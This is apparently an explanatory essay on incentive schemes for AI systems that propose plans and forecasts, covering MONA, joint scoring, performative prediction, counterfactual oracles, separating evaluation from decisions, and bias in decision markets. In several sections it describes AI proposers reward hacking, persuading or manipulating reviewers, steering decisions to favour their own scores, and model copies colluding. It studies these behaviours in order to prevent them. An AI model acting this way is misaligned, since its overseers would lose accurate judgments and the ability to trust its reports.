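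| The AI finishes the task in a simulation | Hacks that work in the simulation |
| The AI finishes the task in the real world | Any hack that ordinary training rewards |

Farquhar and colleagues expect the second option to be right in many cases. Their warning about betting markets also applies to Hanson's proposal. A trader who notices the hidden nationality in a loan summary would expect the agent to score well and bet accordingly. The overseer would then reward the hack without knowing why the price was high. Traders forecast whatever the decision-maker measures, so flaws in that measure carry over to the market price.

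### Persuading the overseer

If the overseer who judges a plan in advance also chooses the plan, that judgment rewards the proposer for being selected. MONA therefore still rewards a proposer for making its plan look better than it is, and Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't prevent single-step hacking.

This is a serious limitation for proposers, because a proposer can submit an entire plan as one step. A plan to upgrade an electricity grid could include looser safety thresholds on page 40 and a new simulator on page 90. That single step would contain the whole hack, and the overseer could prevent it only by noticing it. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. With smaller steps, the decision-maker could approve a factory's site, then its design and then its contractor, but would no longer be comparing complete plans.

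In the Alignment Forum essay *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Steven Byrnes expects this kind of training to teach an AI system to manipulate its reviewers. Its explanations would become more elaborate and eventually turn into disinformation wherever reviewers can't check them. Byrnes also doubts that reviewers would know enough to reward good work. Suppose an AI system designing an airplane proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. This may be an excellent idea, but a reviewer who hasn't followed the project can't tell it from a thousand similar proposals. The reviewer has to identify the useful one, because the AI system's reward doesn't depend on whether the airplane flies.

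These two problems are hard to solve together. If the proposer explains its plan, the reviewer gets the missing context, but the proposer also gets a chance to persuade the reviewer. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that explanations can make single-step hacking more likely.

Supporters of approval reply that the overseer doesn't have to detect a hack for MONA to discourage it. Compressing malicious code earns no extra approval unless it looks like a better idea than leaving the code uncompressed. This is a good answer to hidden hacks, but it doesn't help against persuasion, which works by making a plan look better. Supporters also argue that overseers can take their time during training, when they can commission research, hold tournaments between plans, and use AI tools to look for flaws.

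Supporters also argue that fooling a reviewer is less dangerous than seizing control of whatever produces the reward. Byrnes agrees with Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, that a habit of making proposals look better than they are is unlikely to lead to an AI takeover. But Byrnes thinks a capable system could develop goals about the future that its reviewers never intended, because thinking about consequences helps it predict what they will approve. He also expects a very large loss of capability, since reviewers would reject good ideas they don't understand, such as Move 37.

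### When each side is right

When errors are random, rewarding plans on advance judgment works better than rewarding results only if the overseer judges plans more accurately than the decision-maker measures results. Suppose a model drafts 1,000 plans whose true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the overseer's judgment of each plan has a random error of the same size. On average, the plan that looks best to the overseer is worth about 2.3, while the best plan is worth about 3.2. An equally large error in measuring results would cause the same loss.

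Trained proposers, however, look for plans that produce large errors in their favor. A proposer will probably learn to mislead an overseer sooner than it learns to corrupt a measurement, because misleading takes only words. Corrupting a measurement requires changing something in the world, such as the grid's simulator, and may do much more damage. Approval is therefore better when the proposer, or the system carrying out its plan, could tamper with the measurement, or when results would come too late, provided that overseers can check the plan's claims. Outcome rewards are better when an independent party can measure the result, nobody can judge the plan by reading it (as with many new drugs), and any accident would be small enough to tolerate.

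In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers against using MONA on the systems of the time and recommended improving monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable and developers didn't trust their monitors to catch them all.

Ought described a compromise in which an adviser considers only actions that people would choose in advance. A model trained to predict long-term results then picks among the actions that look about equally good. Errors in the predictor matter less because it can't select a plan that the overseer would have rejected. But the loan experiment with the frozen model suggests that a proposer could still learn to influence such a predictor if the proposer's approval depends on the prediction.

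## Keeping a proposer from influencing its own score

A proposer's report is supposed to influence the decision, but it becomes a problem when it also influences the proposer's score. A proposer can steer the decision-maker towards a plan that is easy to forecast, change the event it is forecasting, or sway whoever judges the result. Della Penna describes the aim as keeping an adviser from writing "its own answer key".

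### Scoring two forecasters against each other

Hudson asks two or more forecasters to predict what every plan would do. The decision-maker runs one plan and gives each forecast for that plan an ordinary proper score. Each forecaster then receives

its own score − the average score of the other forecasters.

The rewards always add up to zero, so this is a zero-sum competition. Hudson calls the method a joint scoring rule.

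An example that Hudson takes from Othman and Sandholm shows what it prevents. One plan succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time. A single forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If the forecaster is honest, the first plan runs and the forecaster averages −0.69. If it claims the first plan has only a 0.2 chance of success, the second plan runs and the forecaster averages −0.56, because a plan that usually fails is easier to forecast than a coin flip.

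With two forecasters, running the easier plan raises both scores equally, so subtracting one score from the other cancels the gain. The lie also fails, because the decision-maker uses the most favorable forecast it receives for each plan. If the second forecaster honestly reports 0.5, the first plan runs anyway. The liar then averages −0.92 and its rival −0.69, so the liar's net score is −0.22.

Relying on the most favorable forecast rewards forecasters for correcting inaccurate claims. In the running example, plan A has a 0.6 chance of success and plan B a 0.4 chance. Suppose both forecasters claim 0.7 for B. If one switches to 0.4, B still runs because of the other's claim, and the honest forecaster earns 0.09 under the quadratic score, whereas a skeptic in a decision market could earn nothing. Correcting an understatement is also rewarded: if both forecasters claim 0.3 for A, either can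 report 0.6, get A run and earn 0.09.

Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no forecaster gains by changing its own report, the decision-maker runs the plan it would choose if it knew the truth and gets an accurate forecast for that plan. This avoids the impossibility result for a single forecaster without ever running a worse plan at random. Hudson also proves that any scoring rule that achieves this while treating all outcomes alike must be zero-sum, so developers are unlikely to create the incentive by accident.

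The forecasts for B are less reliable. In the running example, they could settle anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6. If one forecaster's forecast were outside that range, the other could exploit it. For example, if one reported 0.1, the other could claim 0.61, get B run and earn 0.3² − 0.21², or about 0.046. To get accurate forecasts for several plans, the decision-maker can choose at random among those it finds acceptable and never choose the dangerous ones. With weighted scores, this screening tempted proposers to inflate a forecast to keep a plan eligible. Here an honest forecaster averages zero whichever plan runs, so it gains nothing by keeping a plan eligible.

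The reward doesn't encourage anyone to draft good plans, since equally informed, honest forecasters earn zero however good the plans are. Hudson suggests training a separate model to draft plans and rewarding each draft according to its forecast results, even if nobody carries it out. A persuasive but poor draft would then earn a high reward only if it fooled the forecasters, who lose points when they are wrong.

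A simulation gives the idea some support. Hudson trained models to forecast eight possible outcomes for each of eight plans, while a simulated decision-maker with randomly generated preferences chose among the plans. With ordinary training, the models became better at forecasting the plan that was chosen but worse at forecasting the plans overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, the overall forecasts and the decision-maker's results both kept improving. Zero-sum training between two slightly different forecasts also removed steering that a model had already learned, and did so faster than training in which the forecasts couldn't affect the choice.

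### When one forecaster knows more

Hudson's proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Rival proposers usually don't, because each knows its own plan best. Suppose A's proposer honestly estimates B's chance at 0.1, while B's proposer knows it is 0.4. B's proposer can claim 0.61, get B run and earn the same 0.046 as before. If it reported 0.4, A would run and B's proposer would earn nothing. So a better-informed proposer still has a reason to get its own plan run, which is the incentive the competition was meant to remove.

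The forecasters could instead be two copies of one model, which know the same things. Hudson considers unequal information less worrying in that case. In the simulation, the forecasts differed slightly, but this didn't lead to dishonesty. It is still an open question whether the result holds when forecasters have substantially different information.

Two equally informed forecasters can tell the decision-maker more than Oesterheld and Conitzer's single adviser, because they have a reason to be honest about everything that might happen under the best plan, not only its expected value. But Oesterheld and Conitzer's pair of advisers, one with a share and one with a scored forecast, provides the same information and has the advantage of working even when the two know different things.

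Hudson's method has two advantages of its own. The decision-maker never has to assign a number to the result, and can have preferences that an average can't capture, such as refusing any plan with more than a 1% chance of a fatal accident.

### A forecast that starts a bank run

Even when each plan is forecast separately, a forecast can change how the plan turns out. If a proposer predicts that a factory will fail, lenders may pull out and make the prediction come true. In Hudson's milder example, a professor is choosing where to have lunch. If the options specify only the restaurant, a forecaster can predict a disappointing meal and so push the professor towards a cheap dish.

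Proper scoring rules generally assume that forecasters can't influence the outcomes they are scored on. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* notes that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) still counts self-fulfilling advice among the fundamental problems with AI systems that answer questions.

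Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI system that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers see the forecast and decide whether to withdraw their money. The table applies the quadratic score to the curve from that paper.

| Forecast chance of a run | Actual chance after readers see it | Average score |
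| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 8% | 0.92 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.91 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.76 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.91 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.95 |

Three forecasts, 10%, 60% and 90%, are honest in the sense that each matches the chance of a run that it produces. But the forecaster scores best by announcing that a run is certain, which makes one about 95% likely, because the score rewards accuracy and events with probabilities near 0% or 100% are easier to forecast accurately.

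Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the highest-scoring forecast almost never matches the probabilities it produces unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. In 948 randomly generated cases with five outcomes, the distance between that forecast and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10.

If there are only two outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, a specially designed score can make the error as small as the decision-maker likes, but it has to penalize some mistakes far more than others. One such score, which keeps the error to about 0.01 when the true chance can shift as much as the forecast does, penalizes a small mistake near 2/3 roughly 130,000 times as heavily as one near 1/2. A model trained on it might barely learn to forecast near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small. In *Scoring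 Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also finds that proper scores can reward manipulation, and constructs a simple class of scores that avoids this in a model with two outcomes and audits.

Developers can also avoid the problem in training by publishing a forecast, seeing what happens, and adjusting the next forecast towards that result, without rewarding the model for having affected it. Under suitable conditions, repeating this leads to an honest forecast, but the starting point determines which one. In the bank example, a model that starts at 50% drifts down to 10%, while one that starts at 70% drifts up to 90% and ends up with a bank run, even though both final forecasts are honest.

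### Answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a design that removes this influence. An oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions, and they worry that it might write answers that manipulate its readers into giving it more control. Their counterfactual oracle occasionally has its answer hidden from everyone, at random. An automated system then waits for the result and scores the answer. Whenever people read the answer, the oracle gets zero, so it gains nothing by manipulating them. Its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody read its answer.

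That answer can be wrong once people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would otherwise have earned 6, the network learns to forecast 6, but the company earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 if people read that forecast. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones.

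This is the better answer for some questions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want warnings that help them prevent the harm, not predictions that come true. It also describes a version that hides answers only in the system's internal planning model, so people always receive an answer.

When the forecasts are hidden, a decision-maker has to choose between plans without advice. In the running example, it could hide the forecasts in 5% of decisions and flip a coin between A and B. This would lose 0.005 per decision on average. The score needs no weighting, because the forecasts can't affect the coin flip. But B would run in only 2.5% of decisions, and each test would still lose 0.2 on average, as with weighted scores. Testing a dangerous plan this way is no safer, so the decision-maker would have to leave it out of the coin flip.

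When an oracle's answer is hidden, the decision-maker also has to resist asking a second oracle. If the first oracle expects the decision-maker to ask, it predicts what will happen after people read the second oracle's answer, which brings back the influence that hiding was meant to remove.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a design for choosing research projects that comes closer to rewarding good plans. The decision-maker funds the oracle's choice and a random project from the same list, then rewards the oracle for how much better its choice did than the random one. The oracle picks from a fixed list of safe answers, which limits its chances to persuade. The decision-maker can use its own judgment to compare the projects instead of a formula, but it has to pay for both.

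### Separating the decision from the verdict

None of these designs helps if a proposer can influence the judge who decides whether its plan worked. Della Penna calls the remedy settlement factorization, which means splitting up the jobs that a single call to a language model might do together. For the customer who wants to migrate a production computer system, the process would produce four records:

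1. **A cleaned-up report.** Each provider's submission becomes a standard list of claims, assumptions, evidence and predicted milestones. People can still read the sales language, but it doesn't count as evidence. Two honest reports with the same content should produce the same record, however well either is written.
2. **A public decision.** The customer chooses a provider and a plan and records its findings on reliability, cost and risk. It can use every provider's report.
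3. **A separate evaluation of each provider.** This relies on evidence such as hidden tests, logs of the work and later audits. The evaluator may see the decision and the other providers' reports, but not the report of the provider it is evaluating.
4. **A written account.** This explains the decision and the payments using the earlier records, so it can't introduce a different verdict.

Using separate prompts for the decision and the evaluation isn't enough if the evaluator sees a summary that the provider wrote or uses a grading guide that the provider's report can change.

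Since complete separation may be expensive, Della Penna works out how much influence honesty can survive. Honest reporting remains a provider's best choice if

γ > *D* + 2*L*ε.

- γ (gamma) is the honest-reporting margin, the least that a provider loses on average in payment by misreporting when the evaluation is fully separate.
- *D* is the most that a provider can gain outside the payment by changing the decision, for example by winning the contract.
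- *L* is the most that the payment for a given report can vary with the evaluation.
- ε (epsilon) is the leakage, the largest difference between the probabilities of any verdict under the actual evaluation and under a fully separate one.

Suppose the customer tests every provider's plan on a copy of its system. Each provider predicts whether its plan will pass and gets $10,000 if the evaluator's verdict agrees. One provider believes its plan has a 35% chance of passing. It expects $6,500 if it honestly says no and $3,500 if it says yes, so the difference, γ, is $3,000. Saying yes might also win it a contract, and that chance is worth $1,500 to it on average. *L* is $10,000.

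If the evaluator passes 5% more plans than it should, the honest no earns $6,000 and the false yes earns $4,000. The margin falls by $1,000, which is 2*L*ε. The factor of two appears because the error lowers the honest payment and raises the dishonest one. Honesty is still the better choice, since $3,000 is more than $1,500 + $1,000.

| Leakage (ε) | Margin lost (2*L*ε) | Margin left | Is honesty guaranteed with a $10,000 payment? | Payment must exceed |
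| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $0 | $3,000 | Yes | $5,000 |
| 0.05 | $1,000 | $2,000 | Yes | $7,500 |
| 0.10 | $2,000 | $1,000 | No | $15,000 |
| 0.15 | $3,000 | $0 | No | No amount is enough |

A larger payment can outweigh the provider's interest in the contract, but it can't make up for a badly compromised evaluator because it also raises the reward for exploiting that evaluator. The customer can instead use a fully separate evaluation in a random share of cases. With leakage of 0.10 and a $10,000 payment, that share would need to exceed a quarter. The provider must not be able to predict or influence which cases are chosen.

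The condition is hard to meet in full because it has to hold for every misreport and every belief a provider might have. A provider that thinks its plan has a 49% chance of passing loses only $200 by saying yes, much less than the contract is worth. The guarantee is therefore stronger against large misreports than against small ones. Della Penna also takes the margin γ as given. A customer who can't test rejected plans needs another design, such as Hudson's or random choice, to create that margin.

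### Colluding copies and biased judges

Using two copies of one model solves Hudson's problem of unequal information but makes collusion easier. If both copies claim 0.7 for plan B, each scores zero, the same as if both were honest. Either could gain 0.09 by forecasting honestly instead, and training that treats the other copy's forecast as fixed would reward this. But a capable model might reason that its copy will make the same forecast it does. It would then lose nothing by lying, and even a tiny outside interest in B would make lying worthwhile. The zero-sum rule does stop a group from profiting at the expense of an honest, fully informed forecaster, who never loses on average.

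Armstrong and O'Rourke describe collusion between oracles that are each limited to short, safe answers. If a question has 1,024 possible answers, a decision-maker might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Each half could be harmless alone, but the two together could form a manipulative message. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend checking and rewarding the first oracle's answer before asking the second, which is possible only if each half can be checked separately. Della Penna's design has a similar weakness, because if one company enters the marketplace under several names, one of its reports can help evaluate another.

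Biased evaluators are a problem even when nobody colludes. Della Penna cites research showing that language models used as judges favor text they recognize as their own. An evaluator may therefore prefer plans written in its own style, even if it never sees the provider's report. Such a bias counts towards ε. The customer can test for leakage by changing only a provider's report and checking whether the verdicts change. This can show that leakage is at least a certain size, but in practice it can't show that leakage is small. Adding random noise to the evaluation can guarantee an upper limit on leakage, but it also reduces the margin for honesty.

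There is little evidence that these methods work in practice. Hudson tested joint scoring in a small simulation, and Armstrong and O'Rourke tested their oracle on made-up companies. Della Penna reports no experiments but suggests four. One would gradually reveal a provider's report to its evaluator and measure how quickly the advantage of honesty shrinks.

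## Whether market prices show what a plan would cause

A decision market can mislead a decision-maker even when every trader is honest and nobody manipulates the prices. The decision-maker wants to know what would happen if it chose a plan. Traders get their money back if it doesn't choose the plan, so they only care about what happens in the cases where it does. Outcomes in those cases can differ a lot from what choosing the plan would cause, because a choice is often evidence about the situation that led to it.

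Some supporters of decision markets treat conditional probabilities as if they showed what a decision would cause. Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond* (2026) discusses whether the Democrats would do better with a candidate named Platner in the race or out of it, and describes conditional probabilities as "exactly what a decision maker needs". But if Platner would withdraw only after a serious scandal, the price for a race without him would include the damage from the scandal, so keeping him would look better than it is.

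### A board that acts only in bad times

Suppose traders in two markets bet on what a company's share price will be in six months. One market cancels its bets unless the board dismisses the chief executive, and the other cancels them unless the board keeps him. The company is either healthy or in trouble that only the board knows about, and traders think the two are equally likely. Replacing the chief executive would add $4 to the share price in either case.

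| State of the company | Share price if the board keeps him | Share price if the board dismisses him |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy | $100 | $104 |
| In trouble | $60 | $64 |
| Average | $80 | $84 |

The board dismisses him only if the company is in trouble. Traders therefore pay $64 in the dismissal market and $100 in the other, which makes dismissing him appear to cost $36 a share. The traders haven't made a mistake, because anyone who paid the average of $84 in the dismissal market would lose $20 every time the bet stood.

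In statisticians' notation, these markets estimate P(result | choice), but the decision-maker needs P(result | do(choice)). *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, compares the prices to observational studies in medicine. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomized trials suggest that taking vitamin D might reduce the risk a little.

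A falling share price can cause a dismissal, but a market can avoid this problem by predicting the price well after the decision, since a price six months from now can't cause a dismissal next week. This timing doesn't help when there are hidden reasons for the decision. In Dynomight's example, traders have heard rumors that Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, has come to hate Elon Musk and wants to ruin him. If she fired him, traders would believe the rumors and expect her to damage the company too. The price conditional on firing Musk could therefore be low even if his replacement would be slightly better.

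The objection is older than Dynomight's post. Hanson discussed it in a 1999 talk and calls it decision selection bias. Hanson's slides, *Conditional Markets*, relate it to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to take an action that is evidence of a good result but doesn't cause it. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) describes voters who use a market to learn whether electing Hillary Clinton would affect the risk of a North Korean nuclear attack, and shows how the prices can lead them to the wrong decision. Dynomight also credits 2017 posts by Abram Demski and Caspar Oesterheld. Oesterheld argues that futarchy implements evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it is evidence for rather than by what it causes. *Conditional prediction markets are evidential not causal*, a 2024 post, makes the same distinction.

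### Two coins

Dynomight's main argument is that letting the market make the decision doesn't solve the problem either, even though no board with private information is involved.

Suppose a bent coin is equally likely to land heads 20% or 60% of the time, so its average chance is 40%. A contract that pays $1 for heads is worth 40 cents. Now suppose someone scans the coin after the sale and cancels the contract unless the chance of heads is at least 50%. The contract is then worth 60 cents, because the buyer gets a refund if the coin is the 20% one. In a decision market, other traders act as a less accurate scanner. If they learn that a plan is bad, they push its price down, the plan is rejected, and the bets on it are canceled.

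Market prices can rank two plans in the wrong order. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B either always lands heads (59% chance) or always lands tails (41% chance). The decision-maker will flip whichever coin has the higher price. Without more information, A is the better choice, but a trader who expects others to find out which way B lands should pay more for B. If B always lands heads, its price rises and the trader wins. If it always lands tails, its price falls, B isn't flipped, and the trader gets a refund.

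A commenter on Dynomight's post objected that this works only for bids that don't put B in the lead. A trader who pushes B's price above A's may cause B to be flipped, and would then lose money on average. The objection is right if nobody learns anything more before the market closes. But if new information might still arrive, a trader may gain enough from the refund to bid B into the lead anyway.

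Dynomight also claims to prove that no payout formula can fix the problem if the market refunds everyone whenever the final price is below a cutoff. Suppose two traders both think that a plan's price has a 50% chance of ending above the cutoff, and that the plan would succeed 70% of the time in those cases. In the cases where the price ends below the cutoff, the first trader thinks the plan would succeed 50% of the time and the second thinks 10%, so their overall estimates are 60% and 40%. But they would get a refund in all the cases they disagree about, so both expect the same payment from any bid, and no formula can make them bid differently.

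The argument seems sound, although Dynomight had to strengthen one assumption after a reader found a gap. It resembles Chen and colleagues' proof that every plan needs some chance of running. Like that proof, it doesn't apply if the plan sometimes runs when its price is low. The argument shows only that prices can't always match traders' beliefs about a plan. A market could get the prices wrong and still rank the plans correctly, so the two-coin example matters more for decisions than the theorem does.

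### Bolton Bailey's market

Bolton Bailey, a user of the forecasting website Manifold, turned the two-coin example into a play-money market. Everyone knew the odds for both coins. Twenty-four hours before the market closed, traders would learn whether coin B always landed heads or always landed tails. The coin with the higher closing price would then be flipped, and everyone who had bet on the other coin would get a refund.

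According to the site's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, traders quickly pushed coin B up to 90%, far above its 59% chance of heads. Another user created more markets on the two coins to correct the prices, but the gap remained. A buyer at 90 cents would gain 10 cents if B always landed heads and would nearly always get a refund if it didn't. Traders would set this price if they thought there was a 14% chance that the wrong coin would be flipped after the truth came out.

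The market confirmed Dynomight's prediction about prices, but it provides less evidence about decisions. Dynomight accepts that prices reflected the truth by the time the market closed. Flipping the coin with the higher closing price gives heads about 84% of the time, compared with 60% for always flipping A. A decision-maker would have gone wrong only by acting on the earlier price.

The newsletter argues that the test was artificial in other ways too, because real decision-makers almost never know the exact odds, don't usually schedule the release of key information just before they decide, and needn't rely on a single market. It compares the flaw to gerrymandering, which is a serious problem for republics but not a reason to abandon them. It also reports a later contest in which Manifold users chose moves in a best-of-seven game of rock-paper-scissors by decision market and won 4–3. The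 win is hardly evidence for futarchy, since random play would win such a contest half the time.

Dynomight then proposed a version in which the problem lasts until the market closes. Each day, the organizer draws a random number from 1 to 30. A 1 closes the market, a 2 reveals the truth about coin B, and any other number does nothing. The market is therefore equally likely to close before or after the revelation. If traders are risk-neutral, B should trade at about 74 cents before the revelation, compared with 60 cents for A.

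Here the decision can be wrong as well as the price. If B had only a 45% chance of always landing heads, it would still trade at about 62 cents, so whenever the market closed first, the decision-maker would flip a coin with a 45% chance of heads instead of one with a 60% chance.

### Why Hanson calls the flaw minor

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that prices are badly biased in both of these coin markets and that it would be a mistake to take them at face value. He argues that the bias requires a particular sequence: traders set a price, then information arrives, and then someone decides using that information. If nothing arrives between the price and the decision, the choice can't reveal anything that traders didn't know. Organizers can therefore avoid most of the bias by arranging the decision properly:

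- **Let insiders trade.** If people who know what the decision-maker knows can bet, the prices will include their information. In the example of the chief executive, a board member who knew that the company was in trouble would sell in both markets until the prices reached $60 and $64.
- **Announce the decision just before making it.** Traders then don't have to worry that the decision-maker will learn something later and act on it.
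- **Add an option to wait.** If the decision could come on any day, the organizer can run a fresh market shortly before each day's draw. Traders then price flipping coin A, flipping coin B and putting the decision off. A bet on B then stands only if the decision-maker flips B at that moment, so a trader can't buy B today and rely on a later revelation to cancel the bet. B's price falls back to its honest value.

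In *Decision Selection Bias*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson adds that the market should make the decision directly, using prices from a short period that everyone knows in advance. Organizers should pay extra for information just before that period, so that traders don't hold it back until prices are being measured.

Hanson gives an example of the bias in the same post. Traders know only that a company's values with and without its chief executive lie somewhere in an oval on a graph, while the board knows the exact point. The prices favor keeping the chief executive, though the traders' information favors dismissing him. Hanson says he designed this as a worst case and that the problem is rare across the other ovals he drew. This is weak evidence that the problem is rare in practice, because nobody knows which ovals resemble real decisions.

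Hanson's reply is convincing when market prices determine the decision at a known time, as in MetaDAO's markets. It is less convincing when a decision-maker uses prices as advice and then investigates the plans further, as someone approving a factory would. Insider trading is another problem, since a board member with a large bet might decide in favor of the bet. Bayesian Investor Blog (2005) had already described Hanson's remedies as sounding politically difficult to implement.

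The two sides still disagree about what decision-makers need. In the comments on Dynomight's post, Hanson argued that traders and the decision-maker should use the same kind of conditional estimate, but he took no position on which kind. Dynomight asked him for assumptions under which prices would converge on causal estimates. Hanson's remedies only partly answer this, because they describe how to run a market without proving that its prices would converge on those estimates.

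### Random choices and idle money

Both sides agree that random choice removes the bias. *Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022) suggests rolling a 20-sided die. On 1 to 19, everyone gets a refund and the decision-maker chooses freely, with the option of using the prices. On a 20, the bets stand and a coin flip decides. Nobody's private information can affect the coin flip, so the prices show what each option would cause. Dynomight also suggests raising the stakes on plans that rarely run, as Wang and Pfeiffer's contracts do.

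Hanson prefers to randomly reject 5% of the changes that a market would otherwise accept, because failing to make a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens without the change. A reader asked whether the bets would also have to be conditional on the rejection being random. They would, because bets that stand after any rejection can mostly reflect rejections by the market. If traders think a proposal has an even chance of acceptance, the market rejects it 50% of the time and the random rule another 2.5%, so only one rejection in 21 is random. If acceptance is 99% certain, about five rejections in six are random and the bias is much smaller. Hanson acknowledges that the rule doesn't correct estimates of what happens when the change goes ahead.

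Randomization also makes trading less worthwhile. Suppose a contract costs 40 cents and a trader knows it is worth 50. The trader gains 25% on average if the bet stands, but if the bet has only a 5% chance of standing, the average gain falls to 1.25%. If the money is tied up for a year, a savings account at 4% pays more. Organizers can reduce this problem by deciding quickly, or by running many markets and letting traders use the same money in all of them, because only the randomly selected market will count.

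*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, a more recent post, makes a broader objection. Ordinary prediction markets are good at combining information about events they don't affect, but the post argues that decision markets don't share this strength, since they affect the result they forecast.

### The same bias in a proposer's forecasts

The problem affects any forecast that the decision-maker scores only when a plan runs, including an AI proposer's, even if no money or trading is involved.

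Dynomight's 2022 post gives a similar example. The blogger Scott Alexander had suggested using markets to predict whether he would reinstate a banned commenter if he read their appeal. Suppose an assistant reads the appeals first and forwards only those with at least an 80% chance of success. Every appeal should trade at 80% or more, however bad it is, because anyone who buys at a lower price makes money on average if the appeal is forwarded and gets a refund if it isn't.

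An AI proposer trained on approved plans could learn the same habit. Suppose half of its plans have a hidden flaw that makes them fail, and the rest succeed 80% of the time. An engineer catches every flaw before approval, so the plans that run succeed 80% of the time. A proposer that forecasts before the engineer's check therefore earns its best score by forecasting 0.8 for every plan. That forecast is accurate if the engineer checks the plan. But if the decision-maker drops the check because the forecasts look so good, only 40% of the plans will succeed. The decision-maker may also prefer these plans to a rival's plans that have no hidden flaws and succeed 60% of the time.

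Weighted scores correct this only if the decision-maker sometimes ignores the engineer's objection at random, which is unacceptable if the flaw is dangerous. An easier remedy is to show the engineer's report to the proposer and ask for a new forecast immediately before the decision. This follows Hanson's advice about timing, which is more practical with an AI system that can redo a forecast in seconds than with a market that needs days of trading. But a proposer that sees the decision-maker's notes also learns which arguments are likely to persuade the decision-maker.

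### Measuring the error

None of this shows how large the bias usually is. According to notes published by Open Philanthropy (2014), Hanson wanted to create markets on the share prices of Fortune 500 companies, conditional on whether the chief executive left in the next quarter. These markets would produce many prices but couldn't measure the bias on their own, because boards would still choose when to dismiss chief executives, and nobody would see what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

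*0.836 Bits of Evidence In Favor of Futarchy* comes closer to testing this. Its author opened markets on the results of randomized self-experiments, then ran two of the experiments, one on the Pomodoro method of working in short timed sessions and one on vitamin D₃. Because the experiments were randomized, the market prices can be checked against measured causal effects. But two experiments are far too few, and the author jokes that the calculation in the title is very bad statistical practice.

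A more informative experiment would open two markets on each of several hundred plans. Bets in the first would stand whenever the decision-maker chose the plan in the usual way, while bets in the second would stand only if a random draw selected it. The gap between the two prices would estimate the selection bias, and the results of the randomly selected plans would show whether the second price was accurate. If each plan either succeeds or fails, about 400 randomly selected plans would be enough to detect an average error of 5 percentage points. The organizers could also vary whether the decision-maker received new information after the prices were set, to test Hanson's claim that the bias depends on this.

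The plans would have to be cheap and safe enough to run at random, as were the online experiments that Holzmeister and colleagues chose for replication. Hanson has said he hopes to run laboratory experiments to find reliable ways to make decisions from a history of conditional prices.

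## Scoring plans that were never carried out

When the decision-maker carries out plan A, it doesn't see what plan B would have done, but it has B's text, the proposer's forecast and the records of earlier decisions. Choosing plans at random would give an unbiased test of B, but would sometimes mean carrying out the worse plan. Several methods instead estimate the missing result or use another measure in its place. To be useful for rewarding proposers, the estimate or measure has to track what the plan would have done, and a proposer must not be able to raise it by writing more persuasively.

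### Estimating the result from records

Off-policy evaluation uses records of past choices to estimate how a different choice would have turned out. *DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) gives recommendation engines, advertising and clinical decisions as typical uses, because testing a new policy on real customers or patients can be expensive or risky.

Suppose the company's records cover 1,000 past decisions, and in each of them B had a 5% chance of running. The company also has a statistical model that predicts a value of *m* for B. With φ as the chance that B ran, there are three standard estimates of B's value:

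model-based estimate = *m*

weighted estimate = average of (result ÷ φ if B ran, 0 if it didn't)

doubly robust estimate = *m* + average of ((result − *m*) ÷ φ if B ran, 0 if it didn't)

The weighted estimate divides by φ, the same step that gives forecasters a reason to report honestly when the choice is random. The doubly robust estimate starts from the model's prediction and corrects it using the model's errors when B ran. It is right on average if either the model or the recorded chances of running B are right.

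In the table, B's true chance of success is 0.4 and the model wrongly predicts 0.55.

| Estimate | B ran 50 times, 20 successes | B ran 60 times, 24 successes | The rule never picked B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model-based | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Weighted | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Doubly robust | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.55 |

In the middle column, B happened to run ten more times than expected. This moves the weighted estimate far from 0.4, while the doubly robust estimate stays closer, even though it uses a poor model.

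Rejected plans usually fall in the last column. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) proves that the weighted estimate then misses the whole expected reward of the actions that the old rule never took. According to Tamano, the error of the doubly robust estimate becomes the model's error on those same actions. The estimate for these plans is therefore the model's prediction, with no correction from observed outcomes.

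Researchers have found partial ways around this. Tamano's method uses earlier information about each case. Suppose a clinic never gives a drug to patients whose blood pressure is high today. Grouping patients by last month's reading produces groups that include some patients who got the drug because their pressure is normal today. The estimate is unbiased if the model's error depends only on the drug and last month's reading, not on today's. The method in *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) can use cases near the threshold where a fixed rule switches actions, since the rule took both actions in nearly identical situations. A company that funds every plan with a forecast above 0.6 could compare plans at 0.59 with plans at 0.61.

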